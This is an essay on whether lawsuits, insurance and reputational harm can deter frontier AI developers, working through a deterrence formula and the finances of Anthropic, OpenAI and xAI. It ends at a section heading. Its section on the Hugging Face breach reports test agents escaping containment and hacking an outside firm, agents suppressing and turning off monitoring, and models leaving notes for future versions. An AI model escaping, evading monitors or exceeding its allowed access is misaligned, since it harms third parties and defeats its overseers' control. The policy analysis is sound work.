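# Frontier AI developers that lawsuits and reputation cannot restrain

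## What makes the threat of a lawsuit or a bad name work, and how does it fail?

A frontier AI developer is a person, company, state body or group that trains AI models near the limit of current capability. Such models could seriously harm people who never used them, for instance by helping a criminal write a computer worm. Officials can try to prevent that harm by setting rules and checking that developers follow them. They can also let developers choose their own precautions, on the understanding that courts will make them pay if somebody gets hurt. This second approach works by deterrence and relies mainly on tort liability, the duty to pay damages to people one has wrongfully harmed. Victims enforce that duty through civil lawsuits.

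Deterrence is attractive largely because a developer usually knows its own model better than any official does. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things that bear on the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. The developer's knowledge favours liability, but whether it could pay, and whether anyone could sue it, depends on what kind of developer it is. It could be a large commercial company with customers, shareholders and a bank balance, which is what discussions of AI policy usually picture. It could also be one very rich person's laboratory, a shell company with almost no assets, a state programme, or a scattered group that publishes open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model,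 free for anyone to download and run).

### Lawsuits, insurance and reputation

Courts apply two basic rules to accidents. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that negligence is the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. He also puts the overhead of the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so the case for lawsuits depends largely on whether they make injurers more careful.

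American negligence law already covers frontier developers, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm to test whether it can, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines worldwide. A victim could plausibly win damages by showing that the containment was careless. The outcome is less certain in a second case, where a company releases a model with poor safeguards and a criminal uses it to build the worm. Some courts would let a jury decide whether the company took enough care, while others might hold that the criminal's act was unforeseeable, or that makers should not be liable for what criminals do with their products.

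Another gap in negligence law is that courts ask whether someone took care, not whether the activity was worth the risk to others. After a car crash, for example, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to everybody else on the road. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil uses this comparison to argue that a developer that ran the industry's standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that users could get round the safeguards. Weil wants courts to treat frontier development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where whoever does it pays for any harm, however careful they were. That would be a large step because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, judges are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

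Liability insurance moves the bill to an insurer in return for a premium. The obvious worry is moral hazard: someone with full cover has less reason to be careful. But if the insurer can observe precautions and price them, the policyholder pays for carelessness through the premium, before anyone gets hurt. An insurer can check cheaply that a safety device is in place. It will find it much harder to check how well the staff use it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks insurers could make frontier developers safer with respect to catastrophes, though he doubts that this will happen unless governments require the right kind of cover. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.)

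Intellectual property claims protect the owners of works and secrets, and help the general public only by accident. An author can sue a developer for copying books into its training data, and a rival firm can sue over stolen code or model designs. Courts can award damages and issue injunctions, which are orders to stop, and punish developers that defy them. This can be expensive enough to slow a developer down. But the amount at stake depends on the copied material, not on how dangerous the model is. A developer that licensed all of its data could build a hazardous model without facing a copyright claim.

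A bad name can hurt a firm without a court case, because customers leave, staff quit or ask for more money, lenders raise their rates and investors sell. The best evidence on how much this costs comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines penalties that British authorities imposed on listed firms between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities normally published nothing until a case was over, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time. Any loss in a firm's market value beyond the fine and compensation could therefore be counted as reputational damage, which averaged nearly nine times the fine.

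That figure applies to firms that had wronged their own customers or investors. When the victims were third parties who did not trade with the firm, the announcement had no effect on the share price. People who learn that a bank cheated its clients worry that it will cheat them too, but harm to strangers gives them no such reason to change the terms on which they deal with a firm. The pattern is much the same for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental law lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, used newer data and also found no significant reputational penalty on average.

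The worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who do no business with the developer. A catastrophe might still frighten customers in a way that an illegal discharge into a river does not, because they could take it as evidence about the product they use themselves, but nobody has data on this. The existing evidence gives little reason to expect reputation to make up the difference when damages fall short.

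### The deterrence condition

How much a threat of damages is worth depends on a few quantities. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party chooses how much to spend on care so as to minimise that spending plus the damages it expects to pay. Expected damages are the probability of an accident, times the probability of a lawsuit, times the harm or the party's assets, whichever is smaller. For a single precaution that a developer either takes or leaves, and with one extra term, this becomes a simple test. The developer takes the precaution only if

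c < λ × q × Δp × min(H, A)

- c is what the precaution costs the developer, including delay.
- Δp is the fall in the probability of harm that the precaution brings.
- H is the size of the harm, in money.
- A is the developer's reachable assets: the wealth and insurance that a court could actually take to satisfy a judgment. The expression min(H, A) means the smaller of H and A.
- q is the chance that a court holds the developer liable if the harm occurs.
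- λ (lambda) is the weight that the developer gives to losing money. It is 1 for a business that cares about a dollar of damages exactly as much as a dollar of costs. Shavell's formula has no such term.

Suppose a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is 0.8% of $500 billion, or $4 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But a firm with $20 billion in reachable assets can lose at most $20 billion. Even if it is certain to be held liable and fully attentive to money (q and λ both equal 1), the precaution saves it only 0.8% of that, or $0.16 billion, so it declines. A developer with $400 billion in reachable assets would save $3.2 billion, but it takes the precaution only if λ is above about 0.31.

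The firm with $20 billion is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell observes that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such people therefore take too little care, and they also do things they should not do at all. Suppose the chance of the $500 billion disaster is 1% without the precaution. Training the model then imposes an expected loss of $5 billion on the world, but the small firm expects to bear only $0.2 billion of it. The firm will go ahead with any project that is worth more to it than that.

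Shavell also showed that when a developer's assets can't cover the harm, negligence gives it somewhat more reason to take care than strict liability does. Suppose a $1 billion precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, and courts regard it as due care. Under strict liability, a careful developer still pays in the remaining 0.2% of cases, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by 0.8% of its assets and is worthwhile only if those assets exceed $125 billion. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing, so the precaution saves it the full 1%, and the threshold falls to $100 billion. This advantage is modest, and it disappears if the court cannot tell what due care required.

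A judgment-proof firm usually won't fix the problem by insuring itself either, because much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. That share is 70% for the person with $30,000 who buys full cover for $100,000, and 96% for the firm with $20 billion facing a $500 billion disaster. A firm that is indifferent to risk would therefore buy no cover. Governments can make cover compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve care only where insurers can observe it and weakens the incentive where they cannot. Counting insurance within A therefore makes the formula slightly overstate deterrence, because the money is available to victims but influences the developer only as far as the premium depends on what the developer does.

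There is one respectable argument that limited assets can make people more careful. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little. Beard considered care that costs money, whereas Shavell had treated care as effort, like paying attention while driving, which does not reduce the injurer's wealth. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that victims in effect subsidise spending on safety. A dollar spent on safety is a dollar that victims can no longer take, so if the chance of an accident is p, it costs the injurer only 1 − p dollars.

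With an accident probability of one-half, that subsidy is 50 cents on the dollar and could easily change the firm's decision. For rare disasters the subsidy is tiny, so Beard's result, though correct, makes almost no difference to catastrophic risk. In the example, the firm that spends $1 billion on the precaution has $19 billion left to lose instead of $20 billion, and its chance of losing it is then 0.2%. The subsidy is 0.2% of $1 billion, or $2 million, against a shortfall of $840 million.

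The chance of being held liable, q, may be low because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, or because each lost too little to bother suing. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize economists for using "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose separating injurers who cannot pay from those who are not caught. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only one injurer in four faces judgment, courts can in principle multiply damages by four, so that expected liability again equals the harm. For a harm of $1 billion, the judgment would be $4 billion, which a company with $20 billion could pay. For a harm of $500 billion, it would be $2 trillion, which no company in the example could pay. Multiplying damages also has no effect if q is zero, because the injurer is never held liable.

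Weil proposes a way around the limit set by a developer's assets. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. He calculates that if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, the threat of damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. For the firm with $20 billion, near misses would have to be roughly 25 times as common as the $500 billion disaster. No one knows whether near misses would be that common, and Weil thinks the scheme would do little about the most extreme risks if they were not.

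The weight λ matters when precautions require more than money. A developer that hardly cares about money would mind spending $1 billion on safety as little as paying $1 billion in damages, so λ drops out of both sides when a precaution costs only cash. But precautions also take time and reduce capability. A developer who wants above all to be the first to build a certain system may regard six months of testing as a very large loss, and c has to express that loss in dollars. Shavell's *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985) makes the related point that people become harder to deter as their private benefit from a harmful act grows, and that fines fail once the fine needed is larger than the person's assets. The weight can also exceed 1, since a founder who dreads ruin may take more care than the expected damages alone would justify.

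### Which term fails for which developer

For a very rich individual, the doubtful term is λ. He has assets and a court can find him, but losing a quarter of an enormous fortune might not change how he lives or what he wants to build.

With a shell company, the threat fails because A is small. The law lets people put a risky activity into a separate company, and limited liability, the rule that owners lose at most what they invested, protects the rest of their wealth. Very small assets can also lower q. Miceli and Segerson show that when an injurer's assets do not cover both sides' trial costs, victims do not sue and the injurer takes no care.

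The threat of a lawsuit may not deter a state programme because of sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued without its consent or a statutory exception. Immunity can bring the chance of liability close to zero, even when the state is rich and clearly at fault.

For a dispersed open-source group, the threat also fails through q, but here the problem is identifying who is responsible. Victims may not know whose model did the damage, who trained it, or which of several hundred contributors made the crucial decision.

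Some invented numbers show how far apart these cases are. The disaster and the $1 billion precaution are the same as before.

| Developer | λ | q | A | What the precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company able to pay in full | 1 | 1 | $500 billion | $4 billion |
| Very rich individual | 0.25 | 1 | $400 billion | $800 million |
| Shell company | 1 | 1 | $50 million | $400,000 |
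| State programme with immunity | 1 | 0 | over $500 billion | nothing |
| Dispersed group | 1 | 0.05 | $10 million | $4,000 |

Only the company able to pay in full takes the precaution. The very rich individual comes fairly close, and would take it if it cost less or if they cared slightly more about money. No plausible change of that kind would lead the other three to take it.

Real developers can belong to several classes at once. If a billionaire owns the shell company, A is $50 million regardless of his personal wealth, and with a λ of 0.25 the precaution is worth $100,000 to him. A government can hire a private contractor, and a dispersed group can depend on one rich donor or on a company that trained the original model and published its weights.

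The formula also assumes that the developer knows Δp, but the developer acts on its own estimate. An overconfident founder with $400 billion at stake and a λ of 1, who thinks the precaution lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.8, will expect it to save $0.8 billion and decline to take it. The formula omits other things that Trout says distort care, including competition and the expectation of a government bailout. Its terms can also affect one another. Judges sometimes limit liability because a harm is enormous, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, so q can fall as H rises. Weil gives the extreme example of human extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue.

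Because the terms are multiplied, raising one does little if another is still close to zero. Requiring a dispersed group to hold insurance does not help if no court can find its members. A state that waived its immunity would raise q, but the officials who run the programme would not pay the damages themselves, and Weil expects them to respond more to political incentives than to economic ones.

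## Does the threat work on the big commercial AI companies?

Large commercial developers should be the easiest to deter. Courts can find them, they have money to lose, and they depend on customers and investors. If the threat of damages and a damaged reputation does not make these companies careful, it is unlikely to work on other developers.

### Could they pay?

Trout tested the main developers against a $20 billion bill. He chose that sum because it is about the most insurers would cover for a single company, and he takes no position on how much damage an AI system might do. The largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout thinks their combined cover is at most $20 billion.

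On Trout's 2025 figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft passed easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most of the start-ups looked likely to fail. Their main assets were algorithms, know-how and staff, which are hard to turn into money for victims, and Californian law lets employees leave for a competitor. Anthropic had revenue of about $2 billion a year and a valuation of about $60 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought either company might survive by raising more capital, unless the judgment scared investors away.

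Anthropic and OpenAI are both far richer now. Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share offering on 26 October 2026, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times what it was a year earlier. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. A $20 billion judgment would hurt either company but probably not bankrupt it. Trout's conclusion may still hold for smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, whose yearly revenues he put at about $30 million and $100 million.

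A $500 billion disaster is harder to deter. In the earlier example, a $1 billion precaution lowered the chance of such a disaster by 0.8 percentage points. If Anthropic would lose its whole $122 billion in the disaster, and courts were certain to hold it strictly liable, the precaution would save it $976 million in expected damages. That is slightly less than the precaution costs, so Anthropic would decline it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money on hand at $131 billion, which would raise the saving to $1.05 billion and make the precaution worth buying. Tully expects the share offering to bring in another $100 billion. Added to the $122 billion, that would give Anthropic $222 billion to lose and raise the saving to about $1.8 billion, or about $0.9 billion if victims had only a 50% chance of winning.

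Victims would also have to share the money with other creditors. According to Tully, Anthropic has signed contracts for computing worth $630 billion and cannot cancel about 70% of them, or $441 billion. If the company went bankrupt and its suppliers claimed that whole sum, people with $500 billion in damages would get roughly $65 billion of the $122 billion. This is an extreme case, because suppliers could rent the computers to somebody else and claim only what they lost. Sharing with other creditors also affects compensation more than deterrence, since shareholders lose the same amount whoever receives it.

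Shareholders, however, could lose much more than the company's cash. Trout criticises the standard model of judgment-proof firms for counting only current assets and ignoring future profits. Tully puts Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. A company worth that much could sell new shares to pay a $500 billion judgment, provided investors were still willing to buy them after the disaster. The amount plaintiffs could collect therefore lies somewhere between the company's cash and its market value, and nobody can say where in advance.

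### The cost of falling behind

Trout expected to find that developers' incentives were weak mainly because they lacked assets, as he had argued in earlier work. He now thinks the race for market share matters more. He asks readers to imagine that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He doubts either would behave much differently.

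This conclusion depends partly on the size of the loss used as the test. Insurance could add at most $20 billion, so Trout has good grounds for saying that more insurance would do little to make the richest developers solvent. But he has not shown that they could pay for a much larger disaster. The race and the shortage of assets can both be serious problems, and the race weakens deterrence even at a company that could pay in full.

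The race matters mainly because it makes precautions more expensive. OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue, and such spending makes sense only if being early is very valuable. Many industry leaders also believe that whoever first builds a system with general human-level abilities will shape the future of humanity. Trout points out that this belief affects their behaviour even if it is false.

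Competition encourages some kinds of safety. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a company that fixes the problem gains business. But work on preventing rare catastrophes attracts few customers, and rivals can copy much of what a company learns from it. Trout cites press reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that companies neglect this work. The reports fit his account, though they don't show how long the companies would have spent on testing without rivals.

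Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to this view. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that the company warns investors this could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. A delay that lost the company a tenth of one quarter's sales would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than the $976 million it would save in expected damages. Anthropic would recover little of that by cutting costs, because it has to pay for much of its computing even when the capacity goes unused.

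Mowshowitz also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. If that reading is right, Anthropic thinks delay would harm it severely.

### What insurers will cover

Anthropic also warns investors that a severe AI incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for any one insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. Trout's figures make this plausible. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all their unexpected losses, from storms to car crashes, and a $500 billion disaster would use up nearly half of it.

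Existing insurance policies mostly cover smaller accidents. A policy for professional errors might pay if an AI agent gave a client wrong information or put a bug in its code, and general liability cover might pay if the agent damaged property or injured somebody. The brokers Trout cites expect these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, even though very few mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. More were doing so by late 2025, when Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

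Insurers had little catastrophe coverage to withdraw. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout on any one claim. An insurer that will not pay for a catastrophe has no reason to offer a discount to a developer that makes one less likely.

Even a loss well below that level can exceed a developer's insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Authors had sued the company for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and it agreed to settle in September 2025. The settlement was larger than the company's $1.16 billion revenue for the first half of that year.

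Intellectual property claims can be a serious threat to a large developer. The claim against Anthropic had advantages over a typical accident claim because the authors knew which books Anthropic had copied, and American copyright law lets owners claim a set amount per work without proving what they lost. The settlement paid roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. That gave developers a strong reason to buy their books, but it didn't encourage them to test their models.

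### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to OpenAI's account in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

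OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to a timeline by the security company Rescana, the agents first tried to escape on 9 July and began the break-in on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped them on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence in its own logs only on 18 or 19 July, about a week after the break-in began. The attorney general also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

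The public learned that OpenAI was responsible from the company's own blog post of 21 July (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face was an unusually lucky victim, because it caught the intruders and the developer then admitted they were its own. A hospital or a small firm might have known only that somebody had broken in. It could not have sued a developer it couldn't identify, so q, the chance that a court holds the developer liable, would have been close to zero.

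Even a victim who knows whom to sue needs evidence held by the developer. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the breach, any earlier intrusions, and any model that had left notes for future versions of itself. To win a negligence case, a victim would need such records to show that OpenAI took too little care and that this caused the loss. The attorney general argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

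In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a suit accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gains access to a computer or causes someone else to. The suit relies on a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI therefore cannot simply blame its agents, but the nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which may be difficult if the company did not realise what its agents were doing. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

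Hugging Face may recover little. Rescana reports no sign that the agents tampered with public models or software packages, so its losses are probably mainly the costs of investigation and repairs. California's suit, filed on 16 November, threatens OpenAI with more. The state wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties, and give up profits from the parts of its business that created the risk. None of these remedies depends on how much Hugging Face lost. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that OpenAI also faces lawsuits in eight states over other harms. A large company clearly has to worry about being sued, though these cases are too recent to show what it will have to pay.

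### Would larger damages help?

The breach resembles the near misses for which Weil (2024) wants courts to award punitive damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits people by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

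The same method would turn a $10 million loss at Hugging Face into a judgment of about $2 billion, which OpenAI could pay. But that figure assumes a risk of 0.2%. If the true risk was 0.02%, the extra damages should be $200 million, and if it was 2%, they should be $20 billion. It is hard to see how a jury could tell which is right. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation avoids the problem, but a developer will still find it hard to decide how much to spend on safety if the penalty could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

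American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the victim's loss, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he would prefer legislatures to act, because developers need to know about the penalty before they decide what to do.

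Weil argues for strict liability partly because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so developers can't get the right precautions from regulators or established practice. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for better methods.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), who co-wrote the earlier article about tort law with van der Merwe and others, prefers negligence to strict liability. One of his reasons is that a useful model helps many people who never pay its developer, and strict liability would charge the developer for the harm without crediting it for that help. Weil would subsidize useful work and leave developers to pay for the damage they do. That works in theory, but a government would have to identify the benefits and pay for them.

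Ramakrishnan would still make negligence cases easier to win. When a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, he wants courts to let a jury decide the case even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. He would also make developers liable for purely economic or emotional harm in such cases. Both changes would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which could cite the hacking as evidence without first working out what security OpenAI had in place.

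His larger worry is that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models, because a company that records a danger it has found creates evidence against itself. In the California suit, according to Boone, the attorney general cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned monitoring off, as well as a later OpenAI study which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI's research is being used against it.

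So far OpenAI has not stopped publishing. The report on monitoring appeared in early October, shortly after the nonprofit sued, and the study came out about a month later. This suggests that the threat's effect is not overwhelming, but outsiders cannot know what the company chose not to study or publish.

Strict liability would reduce this problem but not remove it. A developer that must pay whether or not it was careless gains less from staying ignorant, but it can still benefit from having no records that connect its model to the harm. Under Weil's scheme, a jury could also award higher punitive damages because of the developer's internal research. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating risks properly. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, since OpenAI failed to notice an attack by its own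 agents while it was happening.

Weil accepts that liability has limits besides its reliance on near misses. Liability works badly if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He also says it starts to fail if governments take over AI development, or if developers can move to countries whose courts will not enforce the judgments.

### Can companies or insurers police developers?

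In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. This would give rich companies a reason to care about what poorer ones do. Suppose one of seven firms has $20 billion and causes the $500 billion disaster. The other six would owe $480 billion, or $80 billion each. A precaution that lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points would cut their combined expected bill by $3.84 billion, so they would gain even if they paid its entire $1 billion cost. But each would save only $640 million, so at least two would have to agree to share the cost.

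The scheme depends on members that can pay. If three of the six were shell companies with almost no assets, the other three would owe $160 billion each, which is more than Anthropic's $122 billion. The shell companies would have little reason to restrain anybody, because they could not pay their share. A court also has to know who the members are, so it could not bill an anonymous group of volunteers. A state programme would pay only if its government agreed to.

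Trout's preferred solution is a single specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would cover only catastrophes, and governments would have to make developers join. Members would pay for one another's disasters, so they would want the insurer to inspect everyone closely. With no competitors, the insurer would not need to lower its standards to win business. It could also reduce the pressure to race, because a developer that delayed a model to meet the insurer's conditions would know that its main rivals had to meet them too.

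Trout says his employer, the AI insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund this research. His case relies on insurers being good at reducing risk, though. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff dispute that in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), arguing from the experience of cyber insurance that insurers will not make AI much safer. Trout acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record. Some have underpriced risks to gain market share, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

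A mutual with half a dozen large members might do better than a cyber insurer with thousands of small ones. It could afford to place experts inside each company, and it would not be competing for clients. But it would have very little experience to learn from, since the disasters it covered would be rare and perhaps unlike any before. Its members would also own it, and they might all prefer lenient inspections if they thought a disaster unlikely.

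Like shared liability, a mutual can influence only developers that governments can find and that can afford the premiums. Any developer outside the mutual would avoid the premiums and inspections, and could use the savings to catch up with the members.

### What a bad name costs

Anthropic takes the risk to its reputation seriously enough to warn investors about it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a risk. The company also expects that it could lose its customers' trust after a severe AI incident.

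The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of whether customers punish developers for endangering strangers, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July. If they did, OpenAI should have lost ground to its competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled instead, relative to OpenAI and others. Its revenue grew by 45% over the three months, more slowly than before. He attributes Anthropic's struggles to the quality of its recent models, concerns about how it retained customers' data, and a strong new model from OpenAI.

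This evidence covers one quarter and relies on one commentator's explanation, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the breach. Still, it fits the evidence from finance and pollution, where firms paid heavily for wronging their customers and very little for harming other people. Customers who disapproved of OpenAI's conduct also had no obviously safer company to turn to. Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to a headline carried by Fox Business. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesman told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

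Trout calls this a collective action problem. An accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 meltdown that damaged the American nuclear industry, could turn the public against all AI companies. Each company would then suffer for the carelessness of the others and receive only part of the benefit from its own care.

Investors could demand more caution than customers do, but at Anthropic they will have little power to insist on it, even after the company sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz explains that the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company while they stay. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. Other shareholders who think the founders are taking too much risk can sell their shares but cannot replace the founders.

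## What restrains a developer run by one very rich person?

A very rich owner's money is separate from the company's. Some people overlook this and claim that the threat of damages should work unusually well because there is plenty of money for victims to take. Others claim that an owner who wants something more than profit may simply accept the loss. This second claim is harder to test, but there is some evidence from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok.

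### Could victims reach the owner's fortune?

Trout treats xAI as a special case among AI start-ups. Its annualised revenue was only about $100 million at the end of 2024, but Trout thought the company could probably withstand a $20 billion judgment. It controlled a huge supercomputer and had the backing of the world's richest man, then worth about $374 billion.

But Musk had no legal duty to back the company, and limited liability kept his other wealth out of victims' reach unless he chose to rescue the company. Courts do occasionally make owners pay a company's debts, though, and limited liability does not protect someone who commits a wrong himself. A founder who ordered his engineers to remove a safeguard could be sued personally, but the victim would have to prove that he gave the order.

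In the earlier example, a developer could spend $1 billion on a precaution against a $500 billion disaster. If courts could take the whole $374 billion, the precaution would save Musk about $3 billion in expected damages, so he would buy it. If he owned every share of xAI and could lose only those, worth $80 billion at the company's March 2025 valuation, the precaution would save him $640 million, and he would decline it.

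Trout doubted that a cash reserve of $20 billion, or even $80 billion, would change how Musk behaved. If Musk supplied the cash himself, adding $20 billion to his $80 billion stake, the precaution would save him $800 million, less than it costs. Even someone who gave money full weight would decline it, so a refusal would not be evidence about his motives. With $80 billion added, the precaution would save him $1.28 billion, more than it costs. Refusing would then mean that he gave money a low weight (a λ below about 0.78), or that he thought the danger smaller or the delay costlier than the example assumes.

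Trout offers his answer as a gut feeling, and nobody has tested it. Whether an owner pays for cheap precautions would be better evidence. If someone with hundreds of billions of dollars skips a safeguard that costs a few million, a shortage of assets is unlikely to be the reason.

### Who can overrule a founder?

Investors, directors and lenders can restrain a founder only if they have some power over him. Investors have less power if the founder's shares carry extra votes. If he owns 20% of the company and his shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, he has 71% of the votes. He can then choose the directors, who are in no position to overrule him.

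Investors can still refuse to put in more money, but this won't worry a founder who can pay for the work himself or has other investors waiting. By Trout's figures, xAI's valuation in 2025 was about 800 times its annual revenue. People who buy at that price are mostly betting on the founder and are unlikely to oppose him over safety. A company that raises its money by selling shares also avoids the conditions that lenders often attach to loans. If the company is private, outsiders learn much less about its risks than they learned about Anthropic's from its prospectus.

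Altman's position is different, because OpenAI's board did dismiss him in November 2023. He returned after more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. His power came from the staff, because the board could not use its formal authority over him without losing employees OpenAI could not replace.

Musk has kept control of xAI through several changes of ownership. xAI merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought the combined business in February 2026. In May SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Musk as chief executive and offers investors "Class A" stock. In October the boards of SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, formed committees to explore a merger that would dilute everyone's holding except his, Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards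 merger, would dilute all shareholders*. The two companies could agree terms by the end of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Pritchard (2026) in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*.

These deals could strengthen deterrence in one respect, because SpaceX has far more to lose than xAI had on its own. Tesla's shareholders can also reject the merger. Pritchard explains that it needs the votes of half of all Tesla shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. But shareholders would be voting only on ownership and would have no say in how Grok is trained. If SpaceX keeps xAI as a separate subsidiary, limited liability may also protect the parent company much as it protected Musk.

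### The Grok scandals

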